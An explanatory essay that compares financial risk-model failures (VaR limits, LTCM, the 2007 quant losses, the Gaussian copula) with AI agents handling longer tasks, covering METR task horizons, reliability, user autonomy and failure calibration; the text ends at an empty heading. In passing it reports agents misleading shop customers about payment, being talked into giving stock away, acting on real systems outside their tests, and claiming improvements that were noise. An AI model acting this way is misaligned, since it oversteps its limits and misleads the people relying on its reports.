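Banks and investment funds set many of their own risk limits, often by using a model to estimate how much they could lose, whereas regulators decide how far twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport. If the estimated loss on an asset falls, traders may hold more of it, usually with borrowed money, and an error in the model then costs more.

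### How a risk model sets the size of a bet

*Leverage* is the ratio of assets to the owner's own capital. The Minneapolis Fed's *When Genius Failed* gives the example of a sister and brother who each buy a house for about $150,000. She pays the full price, while he puts down $10,000 and borrows the rest, so his leverage is 15. If the houses gain $5,000, she earns 3.3% on her money and he earns 50% on his. If they lose $10,000, she loses 7% of her money and he loses all of his.

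*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a position should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated time, according to a model. *Value at Risk (A)*, a business-school case, describes how it became the most important benchmark for portfolio risk within a few years in the 1990s. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so

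99% one-day VaR = position × daily volatility × 2.33

where volatility is the standard deviation of the daily price change. Suppose a fund has capital of 100 and allows any position with a VaR of up to 10. The largest permitted position is then 10/(2.33 × volatility).

| Estimated daily volatility | Permitted position | Leverage | Loss if the price falls 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 429 | 4.3 | 51.5 |
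| 0.5% | 858 | 8.6 | 103 |

When estimated volatility halves, the permitted position doubles. A 12% fall would then cost more than the fund's capital, although the VaR is 10 in both rows. Drivers seem to offset only part of the safety they gain from seat belts, but a fund that always fills its VaR limit offsets every reduction in measured risk by taking a larger position.

The fund would also have satisfied the international capital rules for banks at the time. These rules used ten-day VaR, which here is about 10 × √10, or 31.6. According to GlobalCapital's *Value-at-Risk and Market Crashes*, the rules multiplied this by at least three to allow for the model's shortcomings. With a multiplier of three, the required capital would be 95, which is less than the fund has.

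Volatility estimates usually come from recent prices, so they are lowest after a calm period. GlobalCapital's *VAR* gives the example of the Thai baht, which had a volatility of only 2–3% while Thailand pegged it to the dollar. When the peg ended on 2 July 1997, the baht lost about 16% of its value in a day. The earlier prices were accurate, but they reflected a peg that the Thai authorities could not maintain for ever.

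### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in 1994. Its leader, John Meriwether, had run a famous group of bond traders at Salomon Brothers, and its partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel memorial prize in economics. For *Arbitrage*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed several of the partners and some of their competitors about how the fund worked and why it nearly collapsed in 1998.

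LTCM specialised in *convergence trades*, bets that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. Royal Dutch and Shell, for example, were separate companies that split the income of one oil business 60:40. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than this split implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares, so it would profit if the gap closed, whatever happened to the price of oil.

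Such gaps are small, so the trades needed leverage to be worthwhile. In one trade that MacKenzie describes, LTCM used $100–125 million of its own capital to support a $5 billion position in bonds and swaps (contracts to exchange fixed for floating interest payments). It made $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7% of the position but 28–35% of the capital.

*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets, reports that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had returns of about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997, LTCM gave $2.7 billion back to investors, which reduced its capital to $4.8 billion, but apparently it did not shrink its positions. In August 1998 it held more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital in January. By the end of August,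 losses had cut its capital to $2.3 billion and raised the ratio to about 54, because losses can increase a fund's leverage even if it borrows nothing more.

The partners appeared to have left a wide margin for error. Correlations between their trades had been 0.1 or less over five years, but Meriwether told MacKenzie that they ran analyses with correlations of about 0.3. Their risk model implied that the fund's value would vary by 14.5% a year, and before the crisis it had varied by only 11%. They also tested the portfolio against a stock-market crash, a default by Italy and the failure of European monetary union.

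On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its ruble debt and devalued the ruble. LTCM had little money in Russia, but the default prompted investors around the world to move into the safest and most easily traded assets. LTCM had mostly bet against such assets and bought riskier or less easily traded ones. It lost $550 million on 21 August and $1.8 billion over the month. According to *Risk Budgeting*, LTCM had told investors to expect a monthly standard deviation of $206 million, so the August loss was almost nine standard deviations.

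Correlations between the trades rose to about 0.7, but this explains only part of the loss. For *n* equally risky positions that each have a standard deviation of *s*, with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the total has a standard deviation of

*s*√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

LTCM had 13 major positions (*n* = 13), so raising their correlation ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the portfolio's standard deviation by only 43%. Even at the higher correlation, the August loss would have been about six standard deviations, which practically never happens under a normal distribution. The individual trades must therefore also have moved much further than the partners expected. According to the official report, losses in single markets did greatly exceed the estimates from conventional risk models.

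### Why unrelated trades fell together

By 1998, many of the same traders held Italian bonds, American mortgages and Shell shares, which had almost nothing in common economically. Some banks and hedge funds had seen LTCM's profits and copied its strategy, working out its trades from the half of each one they could see. Others had found the same opportunities on their own. MacKenzie calls these overlapping holdings a "superportfolio". When some holders had to sell, they pushed prices against the rest, who then had to sell as well.

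Some of the selling began for reasons unrelated to the value of the trades. Salomon's new owner closed its US arbitrage desk in July and gave the desk's positions to staff who sold them quickly because they were not accountable for the losses. A large British bank with no tradition of risk-taking was the first to abandon a popular trade in sterling swaps, because a manager disliked the daily fluctuations.

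MacKenzie tests his explanation by looking for markets where copying LTCM would have a different effect from a general flight to safety. LTCM had sold five-year options on five major stock indices, which exposed it to losses if traders expected larger price swings. Between early summer and September, the expected volatility implied by these options rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points. In Japan, where LTCM had sold no such options, it rose by 4.7 points. The gap between swap rates and government bond yields widened by 23 hundredths of a percentage point in the United States and 40 in Britain, where LTCM had bet that it would narrow. It widened by only 6 in France, where LTCM had bet that it would widen.

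The attacks of 11 September 2001 also led investors to seek safety, but by then far less money was in convergence trades, perhaps a tenth as much. Meriwether's next fund held similar but smaller positions and roughly broke even that month. The comparison supports MacKenzie's explanation, which is based on imitation, though the two shocks differed in other ways. Much of his price data came from that later fund, and blaming imitation rather than recklessness also makes the partners look better.

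LTCM could have survived even the August loss, since it still had about $4 billion in working capital, including a credit line, and was using only $2.1 billion of it. On 2 September Meriwether wrote to investors about the losses, and his letter soon appeared on the internet. That day, the price of the hurricane bonds LTCM was known to own fell by 20%, although the risk of hurricanes had not increased. Banks that had bought options from LTCM could demand more collateral if the options rose in value, and because few trades were taking place, the banks had some freedom to choose the price. These demands cost the fund around $1 billion. In the Risk of Ruin podcast *Inside Long Term Capital*, the partner Eric Rosenfeld recalls that the fund's main broker finally gave notice that it would cut off access to positions and cash.

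The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together fourteen firms, which put $3.6 billion into LTCM in return for 90% of the fund. The Fed had feared that a rapid sale of the fund's holdings would threaten already unsettled markets, according to the congressional audit report *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The premium on Royal Dutch shares, which had passed 17% during the crisis, disappeared in 2001. LTCM had been right about the direction of the price, but its plan also depended on being able to hold its position until the price moved.

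*Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) attributes the fund's losses to its reliance on short-term history and its concentrated risks. A longer history would have included worse crises, but not one in which so many funds held these particular trades. The more important mistake was about how other traders would behave. Rosenfeld told MacKenzie that the partners had expected other traders to buy when prices moved too far apart, which would limit the losses, but in August 1998 those traders were selling. Incentives added to the damage, because leverage raised returns and the managers' fees rose with returns.

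### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Nine years later, similar selling hit funds that chose shares by computer. These *quantitative equity funds* buy hundreds of shares that their models rank highly and bet against hundreds of others, so rises and falls in the whole market should hardly affect them. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable ones suffered record losses, while the main American share index rose on 7 and 8 August. By mid-August, news reports put losses for the month at between 5% and 30%.

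The funds kept their strategies secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple one. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best, on the theory that prices tend to bounce back. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and only 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better technology and calmer markets, among other causes. To earn as much as in 1998, when they assume leverage of 2, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 by 2007. (They count the shares a fund bets against as well as those it owns.)

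With leverage of 8, the simulated strategy had these returns:

| Date in August 2007 | Return |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +23.7% |

These add up to a loss of less than 2% over the week for a fund that kept all its positions. A fund that sold half of them on Thursday evening would have lost about 14%. Many funds sold positions, by choice or because they had reached their borrowing and risk limits.

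Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund sold its shares quickly, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments, and that this forced funds with similar holdings to sell too. The rebound supports this, since shares that fall only because of forced selling should recover when the selling stops. They call the explanation tentative. In a follow-up using transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011) add that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares also contributed by temporarily withdrawing capital, starting on 8 August.

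The strategy's users seem to have erred mainly in not knowing how many others were relying on it. Its prediction that prices would bounce back was still right on average. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress from the bond crisis in August 1998, but by 2007 more firms combined mortgage investments with computer-driven share trading, so a loss in one could force sales in the other.

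### When the model's users move the price

Economists call risk *endogenous* when it comes from the reactions of market participants rather than from outside events. VaR models treat price changes as if the trader had no effect on them. This works for one small trader, but if many traders follow the same model, their trades become one of the main causes of the price changes the model is supposed to predict.

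Suppose every fund in a crowd keeps its leverage at *L*. If the price falls by 1%, each fund loses *L*% of its capital and has to sell (*L* − 1)% of its holdings to restore the ratio. Let *i* be the percentage by which the price drops when the whole crowd sells 1% of its holdings. The forced sales then lower the price by a further *i*(*L* − 1)%, which forces more sales. Adding up all the rounds, an initial fall of 1% becomes approximately

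1/(1 − *i*(*L* − 1))%

With *i* = 0.1, the total fall is 1.5% at the leverage of 4.3 from the VaR example, and about 4% at leverage of 8.6. If the crowd then grows by half, so that *i* = 0.15, each round of selling at leverage of 8.6 is larger than the one before. The price keeps falling until outsiders start buying or the funds stop selling.

The danger therefore depends on what other investors are doing as well as on a fund's own leverage, and past prices don't show most of what other investors are doing. Imitators may make the trade look safer in past data, because their buying helps prices converge sooner, and the trade's success attracts more of them. Unlike a planner who enters unfamiliar territory, the fund keeps making the same trade while the market changes around it.

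VaR limits can make the selling worse. When volatility rises from 0.5% to 1%, the fund in the earlier example has to halve its position, and so does every other fund with the same limit. One trader told MacKenzie that some banks were run by accountants who closed any position that reached its limit. In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, Jorion tested whether the VaR-based capital rules for commercial banks had contributed to the turmoil of 1998. According to *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002), he concluded that the rules could not be blamed and that there was no evidence that such systems destabilise markets. But his evidence concerns the banks' regulatory capital, so it doesn't show how much trading desks sold to stay within their internal limits.

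### Mortgage securities and the Gaussian copula

In the years before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold the payments in slices. The lowest slice absorbed the first defaults, and the senior slice lost money only after defaults had wiped out the slices below it. Rating agencies gave most senior slices their top grade, triple-A. Whether that grade was accurate depended heavily on how likely the loans were to default together.

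A common way of modelling this, especially for securities built from other securities, was the *Gaussian copula*, which the statistician David X. Li applied to credit in 2000. In its simplest form, each loan has a hidden score,

√ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *e*

where *M* is a random factor shared by all the loans, such as the state of the economy, and *e* is luck specific to the borrower. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The loan defaults if its score is below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the loan's own chance of default. The correlation ρ determines how strongly the loans share one fate.

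Take a very large pool whose senior slice loses money if more than 20% of the loans default. The model gives these chances of a loss:

| Chance that each loan defaults | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.6% |

Two fairly modest errors in the inputs raise the risk to the senior slice almost fortyfold.

Banks also gathered the middle slices of many pools into a new pool, called a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO), and divided that into slices again. Suppose each middle slice suffers losses if more than 10% of its loans default. With the original 5% and ρ = 0.1, the chance of this is about 9%. If 100 such slices failed independently, the chance that more than 30 would fail would be less than one in a million. But if *M* is the same for every pool, they all fail or survive together, so the chance is about 9%. Rating agencies assumed some correlation,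 so their error was smaller than this, but pooling the slices protected investors much less than it seemed to.

US house prices had not fallen steeply nationwide since the 1930s, and the detailed loan records that modellers used covered only recent decades. After 2006, prices fell by more than a quarter. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

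Limited historical data and the model's wrong structure both contributed to the losses. In a Gaussian copula with ρ below 1, very extreme events become almost independent of each other, whereas in a panic they happen together. Easy lending also changed the default rates that the model described. It pushed up house prices, which kept defaults low because borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance. Loans therefore looked safest in the data when lending was becoming most reckless.

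Incentives help explain why these errors lasted. Banks that issued the securities paid the agencies to rate them and could switch to another agency, while many lenders sold their loans and did not bear the losses. MacKenzie and Taylor Spears later interviewed specialists who had worked with the copula and found that many knew about its faults. Better mathematics alone would probably not have stopped the lending.

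The insurer AIG repeated part of LTCM's mistake. It had promised to cover losses on CDOs, and its model estimated how many would default. The model left out the collateral AIG would have to hand over if the CDOs' market prices fell. The demands for collateral came well before most of the defaults, and the US government had to rescue the company in September 2008. HNN's *Long-Term Capital*, an opinion article published that month, argued that Wall Street had ignored the lessons of 1998.

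### Whether the models were to blame

Some researchers emphasize leverage more than models. The President's Working Group made excessive leverage its main concern and noted that some banks and securities firms were more leveraged than most hedge funds. MacKenzie points out that LTCM's leverage in early 1998, about 27 to 1, matched the average of the five largest investment banks at the end of that year. He compares blaming leverage to blaming a plane crash on the plane having taken off. Leverage explains why a fund was vulnerable, but not why prices moved against it. Still, without borrowing, LTCM could have waited for the share prices of Royal Dutch and Shell to converge.

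Institutions with simple businesses have also failed in large numbers. More than a thousand American savings and loan associations failed between 1986 and 1995. Many had used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages, a business that required no advanced mathematics but lost money when interest rates rose.

Good models also helped some firms avoid losses. Goldman Sachs began reducing its mortgage risk in December 2006, after its daily accounts and risk measures showed that something was wrong. Yet some of its quantitative funds lost money in August 2007. Renaissance Technologies, one of the most mathematical firms, told investors that a key fund had lost 8.7% early that month, but the firm later prospered. A firm's survival doesn't prove that its models were better, since it may have had less leverage or more luck. Meriwether's second fund, which had come through 2001 well,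 lost 44% in the later crisis and closed in 2009.

It seems that models influenced which risks firms took and leverage determined whether firms could survive being wrong. These effects are hard to separate because firms used the models to justify the leverage.

### What changed after 2008

Regulators dealt with several of these errors. Banks had to calculate VaR for a period of severe stress as well as for recent conditions, so they could no longer take such large positions after a few calm years. New rules also limited leverage without relying on a risk model. With a leverage limit of 5, the fund with capital of 100 could hold no more than 500 however calm the market looked, and a 12% fall would cost it at most 60.

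The Federal Reserve began testing each year whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession. In June 2025 it reported that all 22 banks tested would stay above the minimum capital requirements after about $550 billion in combined losses. Large banks also survived the market panic of March 2020. That is encouraging but imperfect evidence of their resilience, because the Fed bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds within about a month, and nobody knows how the banks would have done without that help.

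Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its large holdings of long-term government-backed bonds. The Fed's main stress-test scenarios for 2022 and 2023 did not cover this loss because they assumed falling rates, and the bank was not yet subject to the tests anyway. Its own model had shown a risk from rising rates, but the Fed's review found that managers changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. Depositors, many of them technology companies with ties to one another, then withdrew $42 billion in a day. The failure involved incentives and crowding, even though the assets were among the simplest a bank can own.

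Some of the leverage has moved to hedge funds and other firms that banking rules don't cover. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, hedge funds rushed to close bets on the gap between swap rates and government bond yields, the same kind of trade that had hurt LTCM. Their selling probably added to the turmoil in the bond market, but no large fund collapsed. In July the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, recommended that governments do more to monitor and contain leverage outside banks. The banking rules appear to have made large banks safer, but part of the danger has moved to firms that regulators know less about.

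Banks can also optimise against stress tests. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models behind its tests and inviting comment on the scenarios, partly because banks had complained that the results were unpredictable. Publication would let outsiders find errors in the models. It would also let every bank choose assets that do well in the same test, which could leave them all exposed to whatever the test omits.

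## AI agents and longer tasks

*AI agents* are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. When agents improve, people can give them the same work and see fewer failures, or give them harder work until they fail as often as before. The second option resembles a fund that always fills its risk limit, so it takes a larger position whenever its measured risk falls. To tell which option people are choosing, we need a way to measure how hard the work is.

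### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it introduced the *task horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is measured in human working time, not the agent's. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

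The best 50% horizon was about 110 minutes in the original paper. It reached 4 hours 49 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Lower readings are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, under a headline that described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

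Agents fail less often than they used to on software tasks of a given length. The original paper attributes this progress mainly to agents being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Part of the gain therefore comes from recovering after surprises rather than avoiding them.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and reveals little about reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate how far an agent can go at higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that failure is equally likely in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The 50% horizon *h* is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and the chance of completing a task of length *t*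 is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting this to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*h*. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task is a series of steps, and failure at any step can end the attempt.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 4 minutes |

Opus 4.5's measured 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that this was about the same as for older models, so someone who needed 80% reliability had gained almost nothing. Mythos Preview should have reached at least 5.2 hours, but its measured figure was about 3.1. (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours, which is still short.)

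Agents may fail mostly near the start of a task, for example by misreading the instructions, and become more reliable after that. Several analysts found this pattern in METR's data, and Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in 2026. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves can't establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.

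Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within every task, but its half-life is 20 hours on half the tasks and one hour on the other half. The agent's overall 50% horizon is then about 3.2 hours. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 62 minutes, but the true figure is 41 minutes, because the hard tasks lower the success rate even when they are short. A user who could tell the two kinds apart could hand over easy tasks of up to 6.4 hours and hard tasks of up to 19 minutes, both at 80% reliability.

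METR's repeated runs show that success rates differ a lot between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that across METR's data, the runs in 83% of the repeated sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

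Researchers can also use repeated runs to test whether the failure rate is constant. If it were constant within each task, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, even if tasks of the same length differed in difficulty. An analysis that Zhao cites found it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, so agents are more consistent on each task than a constant rate allows. The risk of failure may rise as a task goes on, or the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to what agents find difficult. Zhao says researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out which.

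The 27-minute figure may also be partly an artefact. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. If an agent's success rate is close to 80% across that range, a small change in its score could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. That might explain why Opus 4.5 appeared to make no progress at the 80% level, but not the shortfall for Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was well above 30 minutes.

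### From test tasks to research

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. OpenAI has published estimates for work that its own researchers gave to agents in 2026. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the agents' unaided success rates were:

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Researchers could therefore have doubled the length of the tasks they gave the agents and still seen fewer failures. If success keeps falling with task length at the same rate, following the type of curve METR uses, tasks would have to be about five times as long to bring the success rate back to 23%.

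That is evidence for the reduction view, although these are a developer's estimates for its own products. The researchers also chose the tasks. The figures would overstate the improvement if researchers had learned which tasks suit an agent, and understate it if they had moved on to harder tasks of the same length. The total number of failures may still have risen. For tasks of 2 to 4 hours, it would have risen if researchers gave agents at least 43% more of them. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, grew by 62% between September and October alone.

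Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He argues that projections from METR's tests overestimate these figures more than thirtyfold. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it can be much faster.

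Agents do worst where success is hard to check. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models have still improved on these tasks, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

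Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, but the trial shows how an agent can complete every step that a test would check and still miss the purpose of the work.

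Agents can also appear to succeed when they have not. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, a common result of picking the best of many noisy measurements. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

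### How much people hand over

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy used records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It measured *turns*, the stretches of work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, the median turn stayed near 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return from holiday hobby projects to office work may explain the decline.

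The growth stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models, so users were probably learning to trust agents they already had as well as responding to better ones. Anthropic compares its longest turns with METR's five-hour figure for Opus 4.5 and concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. But Anthropic also warns, in the copy of its text that The Greek Courier posted, that the two figures are not directly comparable, because its own is the time an agent works with a user present and METR's is the time a human would need for a test task.

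Experienced users also supervise differently. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with more than 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to watching for trouble. This works well for changes to code that a user can undo, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.

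gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) recounts that, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The higher success rate suggests that users intervened less because the agent needed less help, though carelessness could also explain the drop.

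These figures look more like drivers' response to seat belts than a fund's response to a VaR limit, because users have put only part of the improvement toward more ambitious work. But the figures don't include the overall failure rate for the work people chose to hand over, which we would need to measure how much of the improvement was offset. Programmers can also usually see when code doesn't run, so they may hand over work more sensibly than people whose results take months to check.

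### How the failures change

An agent that fails less often may also fail in a different way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into *bias*, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong result, and *variance*, the inconsistency between repeated attempts:

error = bias² + variance

It defines *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an older model's estimates of some quantity are 3 too high on average, with a variance of 4. Its error is 9 + 4 = 13, of which 31% is variance. A newer model's estimates are only 1 too high on average, with a variance of 2, so its error is 1 + 2 = 3, of which 67% is variance. The newer model is more incoherent by this measure, even though its estimates are less biased and more consistent.

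In the paper's experiments, models failed more incoherently the longer they spent reasoning or acting, even after allowing for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied, but larger models were more incoherent in several settings. The paper concludes that as AI systems take on harder tasks, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures are harder to fix one at a time, because the next attempt may go wrong somewhere else.

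This can be consistent with METR's finding that repeated runs usually have the same outcome. An agent that fails a task six times in six different ways has the same outcome every time in METR's data, but is incoherent by the paper's measure. A user may therefore be able to predict that an agent will fail at a task but not what it will do.

Some failures remain systematic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

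Running a real shop tests an agent on a job with no clear end. In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent found suppliers and took customers' requests, but sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told people to pay into an account that did not exist, and lost money. Later that year the companies gave the job to newer models with better tools. The shop mostly stopped losing money, and Anthropic opened branches in New York and London. But the new agents were ready to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried a version in their newsroom, talked it into giving away much of its stock. The newer agents made fewer of the old pricing mistakes but made new ones involving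 the law and hostile customers. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools.

In 2026, agents from several laboratories surprised their developers by acting on real systems outside their tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls these "high-profile hacking incidents". Task horizons don't measure this kind of harm, because they are based only on whether an agent completed its task.

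### Whether models can predict their own failures

If an agent could recognise the tasks it would fail, it could decline them or ask for help, and attempting more ambitious tasks would bring fewer surprises. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models also learned to predict whether they knew an answer, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

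In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict their own success, including on longer tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. The researchers also let models accept or refuse work when failure was penalized. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too optimistic, so they accepted work they should have refused. After seeing their own failures, some models became more cautious and made much better choices, while others did not.

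These results are from 2025, and later models may do better. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often on complex tasks, and the newsletter Latent Space describes its calibration as "decent". But an agent that has confidently misunderstood its instructions has no reason to ask, because it hasn't noticed anything unclear.

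## Limits on prediction and how planners work around them

An AI agent that misjudges its own abilities could in principle learn to judge them better. Chaotic systems set a firmer limit on prediction because tiny uncertainties in them grow exponentially. Even a planner with the right equations and unlimited computing power can't predict such a system beyond some point. People still get reliable results in a world full of chaotic systems, mostly by choosing plans that don't need long-range predictions.

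### The pinball calculation

In a 2023 example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger simplified pinball to a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, with 5-centimetre gaps between them. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *e* apart.

1. Because the disk is curved, the balls hit it where its surface faces slightly different directions. With a radius *R*, the difference in angle is at least *e*/*R*.
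2. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. Their new directions differ by at least 2*e*/*R*.
3. After crossing a gap of length *L*, the balls are at least 2*eL*/*R* apart, which is 5*e*.

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, so two balls that start an atom's width apart can end up 2.4 centimetres apart. One could then hit the centre of a disk that the other misses completely. Quantum mechanics rules out a much smaller starting uncertainty, since fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

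In general, if errors multiply by *g* at each step and a plan can tolerate an error of Δ, a starting error of ε allows useful predictions for

*n* = ln(Δ/ε)/ln *g*

steps. For the pinball, *g* = 5:

| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only 4.3 bounces, so the returns to better measurement are logarithmic. Weather forecasting has followed a similar path. By 2021, five-day forecasts were as accurate as one-day forecasts had been in 1980, a gain of four days in four decades, according to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021). Heninger and Johnson guess that forecasts have improved steadily because computing power has grown exponentially, but so does the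 difficulty of forecasting further ahead.

The formula may overestimate how far ahead weather can be predicted. In a paper quoted by Physics Today, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some fluids with motion on many scales, reducing the initial error cannot extend the forecast beyond a fixed time. This can happen if errors spread faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes a week to spread from storms to continental weather patterns and half a week to spread from clouds to storms, with the time halving at each smaller scale. However small the initial error, it reaches the continental scale within two weeks.

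### What follows for superintelligence

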